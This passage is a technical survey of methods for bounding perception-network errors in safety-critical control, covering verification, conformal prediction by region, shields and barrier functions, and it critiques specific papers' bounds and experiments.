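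Chou and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a car, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a robot arm holding a rubber duck at an unknown angle.

| | Car | Quadrotor | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the image | Position and heading | Position and tilt | Orientation of the duck |
| Image | 48 × 48, colour and depth | 48 × 48, colour | 80 × 80, colour |
| Training images | 250,000 | 140,000 | 62,500 |
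| Error bound | Buffered, L_p = 0.024, R = 0.69 | Constant, 0.008 | Distance, L_p = 2.45 |
| Average planning time | 2.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Runs that stayed in both tubes | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 100 of 100 |
| Without the domain checks: runs that left the estimation tube | 101 of 150 | 76 of 150 | 44 of 100 |

A second comparison planner computed its tracking tubes as though the state were known exactly. Its car left the tubes in 60 of 150 runs, and its quadrotor did so in 142. In the arm task, the goal was to estimate each of the duck's three angles to within 0.1 radians. The full method succeeded in all 100 runs, and the version without domain checks succeeded in 79. An arm that stayed still, and so had only one view of the duck, succeeded in 7.

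The failures mostly began when the robot left the domain of the training data. Some quadrotor plans went beyond the range of positions in the training images, and the perception error rose sharply. In one arm run, the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck was no longer in the image. Slopes measured inside the domain would not have predicted either error, so the domain checks matter at least as much as the constants.

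With 95% confidence, the 150 runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above 2%, and the simulated disturbances may not have been the worst possible. The quadrotor and arm images contained no noise. The method also requires exact training labels, because two noisy labels at almost the same state would make L_p arbitrarily large. Chou and colleagues leave two problems to future work, the transfer from simulated to real images and the need to know the surroundings in advance.

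### What verification software can prove

A developer has the complete formula for a trained network, but not for the camera or the scene. Formal verification uses this formula to bound the output over a whole set of inputs at once, so the result does not depend on samples. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) compute a range for every neuron, tighten the ranges by linear programming and then refine the most important ones with a more exact method. In a case study, a small network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with 0 and 1 as the ideal outputs. For the version with no activation function in its last layer, the computed bounds on the output change averaged about 0.1 over 100 images, with a maximum of 0.29.

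Such a result limits how much the output changes when the input changes by a bounded amount, but it does not limit the perception error. A network that always returns the centre of the square passes every test of this kind because its output never changes, yet its error reaches 10 m at the edges. Wang and colleagues divide the state error into a part caused by disturbed inputs and a part caused by the network's own inaccuracy. They assume that the second part is zero and call bounding it "in general very challenging".

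The set of inputs is also usually wrong for a moving camera, because verifiers typically let each pixel change only by a small amount, as it might under slight noise. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) shows a traffic sign in which one pixel goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by 10°. A set that allows every pixel to change that much contains almost every possible image, so it would give no useful bound on the output.

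To turn verification into a bound on perception error, a developer needs a set that contains every image the camera could take from a small cell of positions. If the verifier then limits the output change over that set to v, and the cell extends ρ from a training point, the error in the cell is at most

‖e(x_d)‖ + v + ρ.

The last term appears because the true position also changes within the cell. This calculation does not account for the network's estimate changing as the vehicle moves, so the cells have to be small. Obtaining the set of images is the difficult part because g is unknown.

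### Learned image generators

One way to obtain such a set is to train a second network to imitate the camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network to turn the state of a taxiing aircraft into plausible camera images. They fed its output into the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network has only a few inputs, namely the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and a few extra variables for other variation in the images, so existing verification tools can handle it. The same construction could bound a perception error if the developer subtracted the true position from the output.

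The proof then covers the generator's images, not the camera's. Katz's thesis presentation, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), therefore adds a check called recall, which is the share of real images that the generator can reproduce to within a given deviation. Low recall at small deviations shows that the generator misses part of what the camera records. But this check uses the training images, so a shadow or reflection absent from them affects neither the generator nor its recall. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes generators of this kind as the state of the art, and notes that there is no established way to model the range of real-world images mathematically.

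### Camera models built from geometry

Three papers from 2026 avoid a learned generator by restricting the scene to flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings. A formula then gives the object's image from the camera's position and angle.

Durand and colleagues use this formula to bound the value of each pixel over a range of camera movements. They fit linear bounds to sampled values, then search for the largest violation and shift the bounds by that amount. Like Chou and colleagues, they use a Lipschitz constant, but they derive an upper bound on it from the formula instead of estimating it from samples. A standard verifier can then process the resulting set of images. The method was up to 89% faster than earlier work and gave bounds up to 7% tighter. It revealed weaknesses to camera movement in networks from a verification benchmark and in a classifier that detects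 whether a runway is visible. It assumes that no object blocks the view as the camera moves, and each proof starts from one original image.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, aim for a bound over a whole region of camera poses. They compute images on a grid of poses, test the network on all of them and use Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps:

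error ≤ ε_grid + (a + c)(L_cam·L_net + 1).

Here ε_grid is the largest error on the grid, c is the grid spacing, and a is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L_cam and L_net are the Lipschitz constants of the camera model and the network. A grid with 20 steps in each of six pose coordinates has 64 million points, but a computer generates the images, so none have to be collected with a real camera.

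The theorem is flawed as stated because L_cam cannot be finite. The camera model produces binary images, in which a pixel switches from 0 to 1 at some exact pose, so even a tiny movement across that pose changes the image by a whole pixel. The bound can be repaired by counting the pixels that could switch between a pose and its nearest grid point. If there are at most n of them, the image changes by at most √n, and the error is at most ε_grid + c + L_net·√n. With L_net = 0.01 m and n = 100, the last term is 10 cm. Santa Cruz and colleagues treat image noise in the same way: if it alters at most m pixels, it adds L_net·√m. They state that a large obstruction or a change in overall lighting exceeds any such limit. They also estimate a from sampled poses, so the samples may miss the largest value here too, but the repaired bound does not need a.

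In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) estimate a set of poses from an image without a trained pose network. They divide the possible poses into boxes, compute in advance where the target could appear in the image from each box, and discard the boxes that are inconsistent with the actual image. They then use the positions of the target's corners to narrow down the remaining boxes. The true pose was in the resulting set for all 100 simulated runway images and all 138 real images of a road sign. Each image took about two to three seconds to process.

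The sets are wider than their reported volumes suggest. For the best runway target, the average set filled 0.16% of the six-dimensional pose space. If it covered the same fraction of every dimension's range, that fraction would be about 34%, or 34 m of a 100 m sideways range. For the real images, the corresponding fractions are 62% without noise removal and 48% with it.

Ladner and colleagues write that verification of learned pose estimators has so far covered only local robustness, meaning robustness to small changes in a given image. That still seems true for ordinary street scenes. The example vehicle could use the geometric methods if a flat sign of known shape were visible from everywhere in the square, but a van parked in front of the sign would violate those methods' assumptions. Ladner and colleagues' method might then return an empty set, which the vehicle could treat as an alarm.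 If the sign were partly hidden, the method could also return a set that looks normal but excludes the true pose.

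## Calibrating error bounds region by region with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a network's error without a slope bound or a Lipschitz constant, which a developer can estimate but never confirm because they also apply to images that nobody has taken. The developer runs the finished network on held-out data, sorts the errors and takes one of the largest as the bound. With probability 1−α, the bound holds for a new case that arises in the same way as the held-out ones. This guarantee is weaker than a bound that holds for every state in the region.

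### From a sorted list to a bound

Split conformal prediction keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. It has three steps:

1. Give each of N calibration cases a score that is high when the network does badly, such as the perception error in metres.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the kth score as the bound. If k exceeds N, the bound is infinite.

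With 99 cases and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the bound is the fifth-largest error.

If the new score and the 99 old ones all arise in the same way, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in their ranking. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the five largest, so the probability of a miss is at most 5%. Because the proof uses only the ranking, the result doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, the design of the network or the number of pixels.

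The argument does need exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the scores stays the same if someone shuffles their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Successive images from one drive usually don't, because a vehicle that always starts at its charging dock takes its early images in a different place from its late ones. Whole runs do satisfy it if their starts, conditions and noise all come from the same distribution. The developer therefore gives each run a single score, its largest error:

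s = max over k of err(x(k)).

If s for a run is at or below the bound, no error in the run exceeds the bound, however strongly the errors depend on each other. This also holds for perception systems with memory, such as trackers.

The 5% miss rate is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. With only 19 runs, the bound is the largest error among them, and its true miss rate exceeds 5% for 38% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% for 14%. With 1,500 runs, about 95% of calibration sets give a miss rate between 3.9% and 6.1%.

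*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) obtains a separate confidence level 1−δ for the calibration data by choosing the rank from a binomial distribution, which requires independent runs. Each calibration score has a 95% chance of falling below the level that 5% of all runs exceed. The kth score is too low only if at least k scores fall below that level, so the developer picks the smallest k that makes this sufficiently unlikely. For α = δ = 0.05, the largest of 59 scores is enough, whereas Lee and colleagues' formula needs at least 600. (The rule as printed goes one rank higher than necessary, which raises the minimum from 59 to 93.)

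### Calibrating at chosen states

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, believed that they were the first to build conformal bounds into perception-based control. They calibrate at chosen states instead of on runs. At a state x_j, they collect many readings that differ only in their sensor noise, and the sorted errors give a bound E_j for that state. To cover the states in between, they lay a grid over the region so that every state is within c of a grid point. For each state x in the region, the error then satisfies

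err(x) ≤ max over j of E_j + (L_g L_ĥ + 1)c

with probability at least 1−α, where L_ĥ is the Lipschitz constant of the network. If L_gL_ĥ = 1 and c = 10 cm, the second term is 20 cm.

Extending the bound to states without data therefore requires the unknown constants again. Yang and colleagues estimate these constants from samples, which gives only lower limits on them. Their proof also applies the same noise at x and at the nearest grid point, so it needs the noise distribution to be the same at both, although their model lets the noise depend on the state.

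Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car, a tenth of full size, in a corridor 1.5 m wide. A LiDAR scanner measured 64 distances with heavily skewed noise, and a network trained on 400,000 scans estimated the car's position and heading. With 12,500 calibration scans and a coverage of 75%, the bound was 0.34. During operation, 75% of the errors were below 0.32. They then used the bound in a controller with a measurement-robust barrier function, which keeps a margin for perception error. The car avoided the walls in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds, compared with 16 of 100 when the controller treated the estimates as exact.

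The 93% is an experimental result, and the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. The theory guarantees safety with probability 0.75 between one controller update and the next, and 0.75^m over m updates, if the noise at each update is independent of the past. The time between updates is the controller's margin of 0.35 minus the bound of 0.34, divided by the maximum speed. At √2 m/s, this is 7 milliseconds, or about 4,200 updates per run, and 0.75^4,200 is effectively zero. A 95% guarantee for the run would need α ≈ 0.000012 and about 83,000 readings at every grid point. The car did much better than the guarantee because a single miss rarely causes a crash.

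### One bound for each region

A single bound for the whole run has to cover the errors at the worst place on the route. If the example vehicle's errors stay below 0.2 m in most of the square but reach 1 m beside a blank wall that it passes on every run, the bound is about 1 m everywhere.

Waite and colleagues therefore calibrate each of M regions separately, with a miss probability of α/M. A run's score for a region is its largest error while it is there. Their main experiment uses 1,500 runs for the bounds, α = 0.05 and up to seven regions. With M = 7, each region's share is 0.05/7 ≈ 0.00714, and the rank is

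k = ⌈1,501 · (1 − 0.00714)⌉ = ⌈1,490.3⌉ = 1,491.

The bound is the 1,491st of 1,500 scores in increasing order, which is the tenth-largest error. With only one region, it would be the 75th-largest. A finite bound requires at least 139 runs, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores.

Dividing the states thus makes the rank stricter in every region, and it pays only if the errors differ enough between regions. Waite and colleagues look for a division that keeps the reachable sets small. A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time, considering its possible starts and the error bounds. Computing these sets takes too long to repeat for thousands of candidate divisions, so the search minimises a simpler quantity:

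loss = sum over all recorded states of w_i · 0.9^t · ε_i.

Here i is the region containing the state, ε_i is its bound, w_i is the share of all recorded states in that region, and t is the time step. A region with twice as many recorded states counts four times as much, because it adds twice as many terms and each has twice the weight. The factor 0.9^t, which falls to about a tenth by step 22, gives early steps more weight because an early error widens every later reachable set. A genetic algorithm searches for the region boundaries by combining and randomly altering the best divisions found so far.

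### The mountain car

Waite and colleagues tested their bounds on the mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to roll back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. One network estimates the car's position from a grey-scale image, and a second network, which also receives the exact velocity, chooses the thrust. They trained the perception network on images with varying contrast, then blurred the images in all 4,000 recorded runs, which made the errors much larger at some positions than at others. The bounds can still be valid because the calibration runs have the same blur as the test runs. They used half of the runs for calibration, including 500 for choosing the regions, and the other half for testing.

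The comparison method, by Cleaveland and colleagues (2024), gives every time step its own bound. Its largest reachable set over 90 steps was 0.225 units wide on a track 1.8 units long, and the computation took 1,044 seconds on average. The table gives the corresponding results for bounds that depend on position.

| Regions | Largest set, equal regions | Largest set, optimised regions | Time, optimised regions |
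|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 2,261 s |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 | 2,729 s |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 3,323 s |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

A single bound gives a set that covers more than half the track, so it is nearly useless for a safety proof. Seven optimised regions reduce the width to 0.115, about half that of the time-based method, but take five times the computing time. The position of the boundaries matters as much as their number. The largest set more than doubles when the number of equal regions rises from four to five, probably because the new boundaries separate the blurred stretches less well.

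The extra time comes from reachable sets that cross a boundary between regions. Different error bounds apply to the two parts of such a set, so the software has to follow each part as a separate branch. If it never discards branches that lie inside others, seven regions take 11,605 seconds. Merging branches more aggressively takes 3,096 seconds but widens the largest set to 0.154.

These sets come from starts between −0.51 and −0.49, but the calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45. The miss rate could be 5% over all starts and still be 25% in the middle fifth.

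### A stronger comparison and a LiDAR race car

Geng and colleagues repeated the mountain-car experiment in December 2025 with a better-tuned time-based method. Using 200 runs instead of 100 to set its weights reduced its largest reachable set from 0.225 to 0.177. The seven-region method still gave 0.115, so its advantage shrank from 49% to 35%. Allowing the regions unequal shares of α made almost no difference, giving a largest set of 0.114. The seven-region method with equal shares took 256 hours of total computing time, and the time-based method took 48 hours.

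The seven-region method's bounds covered every error in 95.2% of the 2,000 test runs, and the tuned time-based method's bounds did so in 94.2%. Both results are consistent with the 95% target, because calibration and test sets of this size routinely produce deviations of 0.7 percentage points.

Geng and colleagues' new case study is a race car that takes a corner using 21 LiDAR distances and is the same scale as Yang and colleagues' car. A network and a particle filter, which tracks many candidate positions over time, estimate how far the car is from its intended path. Most large errors occur near the corner, so Geng and colleagues divided the floor plan along both axes. They used 1,000 runs to choose the regions and another 1,000 to set the error bounds.

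| Race car | Nine regions, unequal shares | Best time-based result by area |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Smallest proven distance to a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs with every error covered | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 212.5 hours | 195.5 hours |

The two methods are nearly equal in area. Calibrating by region adds about 1 cm of proven clearance, which matters for a safety case, but that gain hardly justifies a more complicated method. The higher coverage suggests that the union bound leaves some of the permitted misses unused, because it counts a run that misses in two regions twice.

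Most of the branching in this study occurs because the controller always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the error bound leaves the direction uncertain, the reachable set splits. Geng and colleagues group similar branches and enclose each group in one larger set. With a limit of 300 branches per step, the calculation takes the 212.5 hours in the table. A limit of 50 takes 74 hours and still proves a clearance of 19.9 cm, but with a limit of 25 the proven clearance falls to 9.0 cm.

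### Regions that few runs visit

The tenth-largest error is a sensible bound only if most runs enter the region. Suppose only 30 of the 1,500 runs do, and the developer gives the other 1,470 a score of zero. Nine of the 30 visiting runs then have errors above the bound. The guarantee still holds across all runs, but a vehicle that enters the region has about a 30% chance of an error above the bound. If only nine runs entered the region, the bound would be zero, which would imply perfect perception in a region where the network may perform worst.

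The developer can instead rank only the runs that visit the region. The guarantee then applies to each new run that enters the region. But with 30 visiting runs, the required rank is ⌈31 · 0.99286⌉ = 31, which exceeds the number of runs, so the bound is infinite. Geng and colleagues mention such infinite bounds and steer their search away from divisions that produce them.

Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, for each region, rank only the runs that visit it. Each of their robots uses a camera to follow another robot, which it must keep in view. The errors grow towards the edge of the image, so they define the regions by distance from that edge. They assign the robot to a region by its estimated state, both in calibration and in operation, so the robot can look up its current bound even if an estimation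 error has put it in the wrong region. Waite and colleagues use the true state, which is available in a reachability calculation but which a moving vehicle doesn't have access to. In simulation, Suganda and Hu's robots held their formations more reliably than with a single bound.

For the example vehicle, a developer might divide the square into sixteen regions of 5 m by 5 m. Each region's share is 0.05/16 = 0.003125, so a finite bound requires 319 runs that visit the region. If a one-minute run passes through four regions on average and the visits are evenly spread, the developer needs 1,276 runs, or 21 hours of driving. To be 95% confident that all sixteen miss rates stay within their shares, the developer needs 1,843 visiting runs per region, or about five days of driving.

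### Shields for agents with a few states

Some controllers need only a coarse description of the state, such as whether an aircraft is left or right of the centreline. For such systems, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction to return a set of possible states from the perception network instead of a single one. They calibrate the set to be large enough to contain the true state with probability 1−α.

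A shield is a table of the actions that the controller may take in each state. Scarbro and colleagues first build one that assumes perfect perception. It permits an action only if the controller can then keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a chosen number of steps at or below a limit λ. In operation, the controller may take an action only if the shield permits it in every state of the predicted set. For example, if the aircraft could be either at the left edge or just left of the centreline, it may not turn left, because that would be unsafe at the edge. If the shield permits no single action across all states of the set, the system is stuck and has to stop or request help.

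Scarbro and colleagues used a small simulated robot in place of an aircraft on a taxiway. The network distinguished 15 states, combining five sideways positions with three headings, and the robot could go left, right or straight on. They collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration. They then measured how often the network predicted each set in each state, and a verification program used these frequencies to calculate the probability that the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far within 30 steps.

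Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% and 99.5% lowered the probability of failure but made the predicted sets larger, so the aircraft got stuck more often. It completed its task more often at 95% than with an ordinary shield that uses a single estimate, but less often at the higher levels. Some of the reduction in failures therefore comes from the aircraft stopping, since a stopped aircraft can't leave the taxiway. The calculation assumes that the predicted set depends only on the current state. A shadow that causes network errors in several images in a row would make failures more likely than calculated.

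Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for whole runs only when perception is perfect and the system never gets stuck. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1, the strictest limit they tested, this is 96% for 30 steps, so the bound is weak over a run of that length even without perception errors. With imperfect perception, they aim to show that each permitted action is probably safe, but they don't establish this because their calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway. The images would have to come from an aircraft that the shield already controls.

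### Changing the controller

Scarbro and colleagues' difficulty is a general one, because conformal bounds require on-policy data, meaning data from the controller the vehicle will use in operation. Suppose the example vehicle's errors stay below 0.3 m except in a strip along the north wall, where they reach 2 m. The controller used for calibration enters the strip in 1% of runs, so the 95% bound is at most 0.3 m. An engineer then shortens the route, and half of the runs cross the strip. The miss rate rises from about 5% to at least 50%, although the network, the camera and the square have not changed.

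Using the bound in the controller changes the controller. The bound determines how much margin the vehicle keeps, the margin affects where it drives, and the places it visits determine the errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem of this kind for robots among pedestrians, who react to the robot's behaviour. Suganda and Hu assume that the calibration runs and later runs come from the same controller, but their controller uses the bounds computed from the calibration runs. Waite and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the controller before calibration and using the bounds only to verify it.

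Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that this can make a safe system unsafe. Their example concerns errors in a model of the vehicle's motion, but the mechanism is the same. A vehicle on a line must stay at x ≥ 0. The model predicts a velocity of u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. During calibration, the input is a constant negative number, which always moves the vehicle away from the boundary. Every calibration run is safe, and the runs give a bound r on the model error. A controller that uses the model and allows for an error of r applies an input of at least r at the boundary. The true velocity there is then −r or less, so the vehicle crosses the boundary. The model error at that moment is at least twice the calibrated bound.

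*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out that a new controller can change the distribution of errors even within one region. For example, if a region 5 m deep includes the strip along the north wall, a controller that drives closer to the wall than the calibration runs did will have larger errors in that region. The safest remedy is to collect new runs after every change of controller. Some researchers instead enlarge the bound to allow for a limited shift in the data.

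A developer can also estimate error rates separately for each state, as in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026). The probability that the network mistakes one state for another doesn't depend on how often the controller visits that state. Scarbro and Mangal compute a confidence interval for each of these probabilities, and their shield permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe for all error rates within the intervals. In four simulated case studies, this approach and its variants were safer than earlier shields, but the version with a proof was too slow for the largest models. The approach also treats each state as a single point. One of the 15 taxiway states covers a range of positions, and a new controller may spend more time in the part of that range where the network does worst.

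## Keeping the system inside the region where the bound holds

A uniform error bound applies only while the vehicle is inside the operating region, and whether the vehicle stays inside depends on the size of its perception errors. Assuming that the bound holds to prove that the vehicle stays inside, or the reverse, would be circular. Induction over time steps avoids this circularity and gives a condition that links the error bound, the controller and the route.

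### An induction over time steps

The induction works because a perception error has no immediate effect on the vehicle's position. In the model x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the image at step k influences the input u(k), which first affects the state at step k+1. The position at step k+1 therefore depends on errors only up to step k.

Dean and Recht assume a linear controller, so the vehicle's position is the one it would have under perfect perception plus a weighted sum of past errors. Let r_max be the largest value of ‖Cx‖∞ that the vehicle would reach under perfect perception, over all permitted starting states and references. Let G be the closed-loop sensitivity, here the largest deviation in position that errors of size one can cause. The argument has four steps:

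1. At step 0, no perception error has affected the vehicle yet, so its position is within r_max, which must be less than r.
2. Suppose the vehicle has been in the region at every step up to k. The error bound then applies to every image so far, and all the errors are at most ε.
3. At step k+1, the position is therefore at most r_max + Gε from the centre on each axis.
4. If r_max + Gε ≤ r, the vehicle is still in the region, and the argument repeats from step 2.

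The vehicle therefore never leaves the region, provided that

ε ≤ (r − r_max)/G.

This is the condition in Dean and Recht's Proposition 1, although they leave the induction implicit in their printed proof. If the uniform bound holds with confidence 1−δ, the conclusion holds with the same confidence for any number of steps. A bound with a per-image miss rate α would not be enough, because step 2 could then fail at any image.

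An engineer can find G by simulating a 1 m error in a single image and recording how far it displaces the vehicle at each later step. G is the sum of the absolute displacements, because the errors in the worst sequence have signs that make all their displacements point the same way. In the one-dimensional example with a = 1.2, this sum is the factor of 1.4 found earlier.

Suppose the example vehicle's route keeps it within r_max = 8 m of the centre and its controller has G = 4. With r = 10 m, ε must then be at most 0.5 m. The 0.64 m that the sampling theorem gives for 1.2 million images is too large, because 8 + 4 · 0.64 = 10.56 m, which exceeds r. Retuning the controller to G = 3 raises the limit on ε to 0.67 m without any new data, as long as r_max doesn't rise. Keeping the route within 7.44 m of the centre would also work. Collecting more data is the slowest option, because by the same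 formula a bound of 0.5 m takes about 2.5 million images, or roughly another five months of driving.

Retuning also has a limit, because G can't be less than 1. If the vehicle's camera estimate is always 1 m too far east, a working controller will hold the vehicle 1 m too far west. In the example, no linear controller could make an error bound above 2 m acceptable. For a system that multiplies its position by 1.2 at each step without control, the minimum G is 1.2.

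### Building the condition into the controller

Engineers usually design a controller by choosing its feedback gains, but G depends on these gains in a complicated way. Dean and Recht instead use system level synthesis, in which the designer chooses the closed-loop responses directly. A response describes how a reference, a disturbance or a perception error at one step affects the state and the input at every later step. The responses must satisfy linear equations derived from A, B and C, and any solution corresponds to a controller that an engineer can build. Since G is a sum of absolute values of response entries, the condition r_max + Gε ≤ r is a convex constraint in the design problem.

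The basic model has no wind or wheel slip, but the method can include any disturbance of bounded size by adding its largest effect to r_max. For a changing reference, r_max is the distance to the farthest reference point plus the vehicle's largest possible deviation from the reference. A controller that follows the reference closely leaves more room for perception errors but usually reacts more strongly to them, so the optimiser has to balance the two.

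### How much tracking performance the errors cost

Dean and Recht's Proposition 1 also limits how much worse the vehicle follows its route when the controller uses ĥ instead of the true map h. The cost is the largest weighted tracking error or control input at any step, for the worst permitted start and reference. Using ĥ increases this cost by at most ε times a version of the sensitivity that includes the weights and the control inputs. If the cost counts only position error in metres, the limit is Gε, or 2 m in the example with G = 4 and ε = 0.5 m.

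Corollary 1 combines this with the sampling theorem. If the developer samples targets within 2r_max of the centre and chooses the best bandwidth, then with probability at least 1−δ

extra cost ≤ 4L_gL_h r_max · (4p²σ_η⁴/T)^(1/(p+4)) · G_c · √ln(T²/δ),

where G_c is the weighted sensitivity. T must be at least 4p²σ_η⁴(10L_gL_hG√ln(T²/δ))^(p+4), which is a simplified form of the requirement that the vehicle stay in the region.

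The corollary shows how the cost falls with more data, but it is no use for deciding how much to collect. For the example square, it sets r_max to 7.07 m and, with G = 4, requires about 1.3 trillion images to guarantee an error of 0.71 m. The cruder argument without averaging guaranteed 0.60 m with about 33,000 images. That bound already satisfies the condition in Proposition 1 for the same vehicle and controller, since 7.07 + 4 · 0.60 = 9.47 m.

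### Staying near the training data

A network trained on images from a few routes has no uniform bound over the whole square. Within some distance ρ of a training point, it may still have a slope bound S, which limits how fast its error grows with distance from that point. In 2019, Dean and colleagues proved that a suitable controller can keep a vehicle close enough to its training data for such a bound to apply. The feedback is stronger here because a larger error takes the vehicle farther from the data, where the bound allows an even larger error.

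Let ε₀ be the largest error at the training points and d the farthest that the vehicle would be from them under perfect perception. Let E be the largest error and D the largest distance from the data during a run. As long as D ≤ ρ,

E ≤ ε₀ + S·D and D ≤ d + G·E.

Inserting the second inequality into the first gives E ≤ ε₀ + S·d + SG·E. If SG < 1, it follows that

E ≤ (ε₀ + S·d)/(1 − SG) and D ≤ (d + Gε₀)/(1 − SG).

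The limit on D must not exceed ρ, which is the case if

G ≤ (1 − d/ρ)/(S + ε₀/ρ).

The same induction as before shows that the vehicle then never gets farther than ρ from the data.

The printed theorem has d + ε₀ in the numerator of the error bound, but its proof gives ε₀ + S·d, so a factor of S appears to be missing. The printed bound is valid but larger than necessary when S is below 1, and too small when S is above 1. It is still valid for the example vehicle, whose G is at least 1, so SG < 1 implies S < 1.

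The network from the earlier example has ε₀ = 0.05 m, S = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5 m. On a route with d = 0.1 m, the condition allows a sensitivity G of up to 2.7. With G = 2, the vehicle stays within 33 cm of the data and its error is at most 12 cm, compared with 25 cm from the printed formula. With G = 4, the condition fails. It also fails for G = 2 if the developer uses the slope of 0.34, which includes a margin for gaps between samples, because the limit on G then falls to 1.8.

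The route affects this condition through d, which consists of the reference's distance from the training data and the vehicle's tracking error. Larger steps between waypoints increase the tracking error. A route with larger steps, or one farther from the training data, therefore needs a better network or a less sensitive controller.

### A case in which the condition is exact

Such conditions are often stricter than necessary because they assume that every error does the most harm it can. Dean and colleagues show, however, that their condition can't be relaxed in general. They consider a vehicle that must return to the origin, where perception is exact, under a controller for which a constant error is the most harmful kind. For every such controller, some error function with slope 1/G prevents the vehicle from settling at the origin.

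The one-dimensional system shows why. With the reference at 0, it follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.7e(k), and G = 1.4. Suppose the map underestimates every distance from the origin by a fraction S, so that e = −S·x. The state is then multiplied by 0.5 + 0.7S at each step. At S = 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71, this factor is exactly 1, and a displaced vehicle stays where it is. At S = 0.75, the factor is 1.025, so the vehicle drifts away from the origin.

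If the map instead overestimates distances by the same proportion, the factor is 0.5 − 0.7S, and the system remains stable up to a slope of about 2.1. A developer who knew the direction of the errors could allow a steeper slope, but a slope bound limits only the size of the errors and doesn't give their direction.

### Tests in a driving simulator

Dean and colleagues compared three kinds of controller. The first minimises average cost under normally distributed noise, the second minimises the worst case for noise of a fixed size, and the third also satisfies the condition on G. They tested the controllers with the three perception maps they had used to check the slope bound, one on synthetic images and two on dashboard images from the CARLA simulator. They collected training data by having a controller with access to the exact state follow the reference with small random perturbations.

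Only the controllers that satisfied the condition kept the vehicle near the training data. The theorem applies to every run, but the results are medians and quartiles of the tracking error over 200 runs, which would not show a failure in, say, 5% of runs.

Dean and Recht did not optimise their controller for perception errors in their CARLA tests. They used the one that had collected the training data and asked it to follow the path

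(a · sin(2πk/100), 2 · cos(2πk/100)),

where one unit is 20 m for the drone.

The feedback gains they describe give a sensitivity of about 1.8 per coordinate. With a = 1.9, the drone's near-circular path leaves a 3 m margin to the inner edge of the ring sampled in training. Once the drone has settled on the path, errors of up to about 1.2 m per coordinate can't push it out of the ring, which is consistent with its success in the simulation. With a = 1.6, about 40% of the path lies outside the ring. The drone would leave the ring even with perfect perception, so the condition fails for every ε, and the drone did lose stability.

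The car failed even at a = 1.9 because its training data lacked headings. The training circles supplied roughly one heading for each position, and every steering correction turned the camera away from that heading. The theorem assumes that the image depends only on Cx, but here the image also depended on the heading, which Cx left out.

Dean and Recht also let the car use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which adds each new image to a map of the surroundings and starts from the previous position estimate. The car then completed the path, although SLAM made large errors where a wall or a statue blocked the view. An error bound for a perception map that uses a single image would not cover SLAM.

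### Barrier functions with a margin for estimation error

The results so far assume linear dynamics, but a car's response to its controls depends on its heading and speed. For such systems, engineers often use a control barrier function b(x), which is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller keeps the rate of change of b at or above −c·b(x) for some chosen c > 0. This lets b decrease, but the allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. A vehicle that starts inside the safe set therefore never leaves it, so the set is called invariant. In practice, a filter takes the input that a planner requests and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

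The rate of change of b has the form φ(x) + ψ(x)·u, where φ describes the vehicle's natural motion and ψ the effect of the input. If the filter uses the estimated state x̂, the condition may hold there but fail at the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore require

φ(x̂) + ψ(x̂)·u + c·b(x̂) ≥ ε(L_φ + c·L_b + L_ψ‖u‖),

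where L_φ, L_b and L_ψ are the Lipschitz constants of the three functions. The true state is within ε of x̂, and over that distance the left side can fall by at most the right side. The original condition therefore holds at the true state as well. The error bound has to hold only inside the safe set, which the vehicle doesn't leave.

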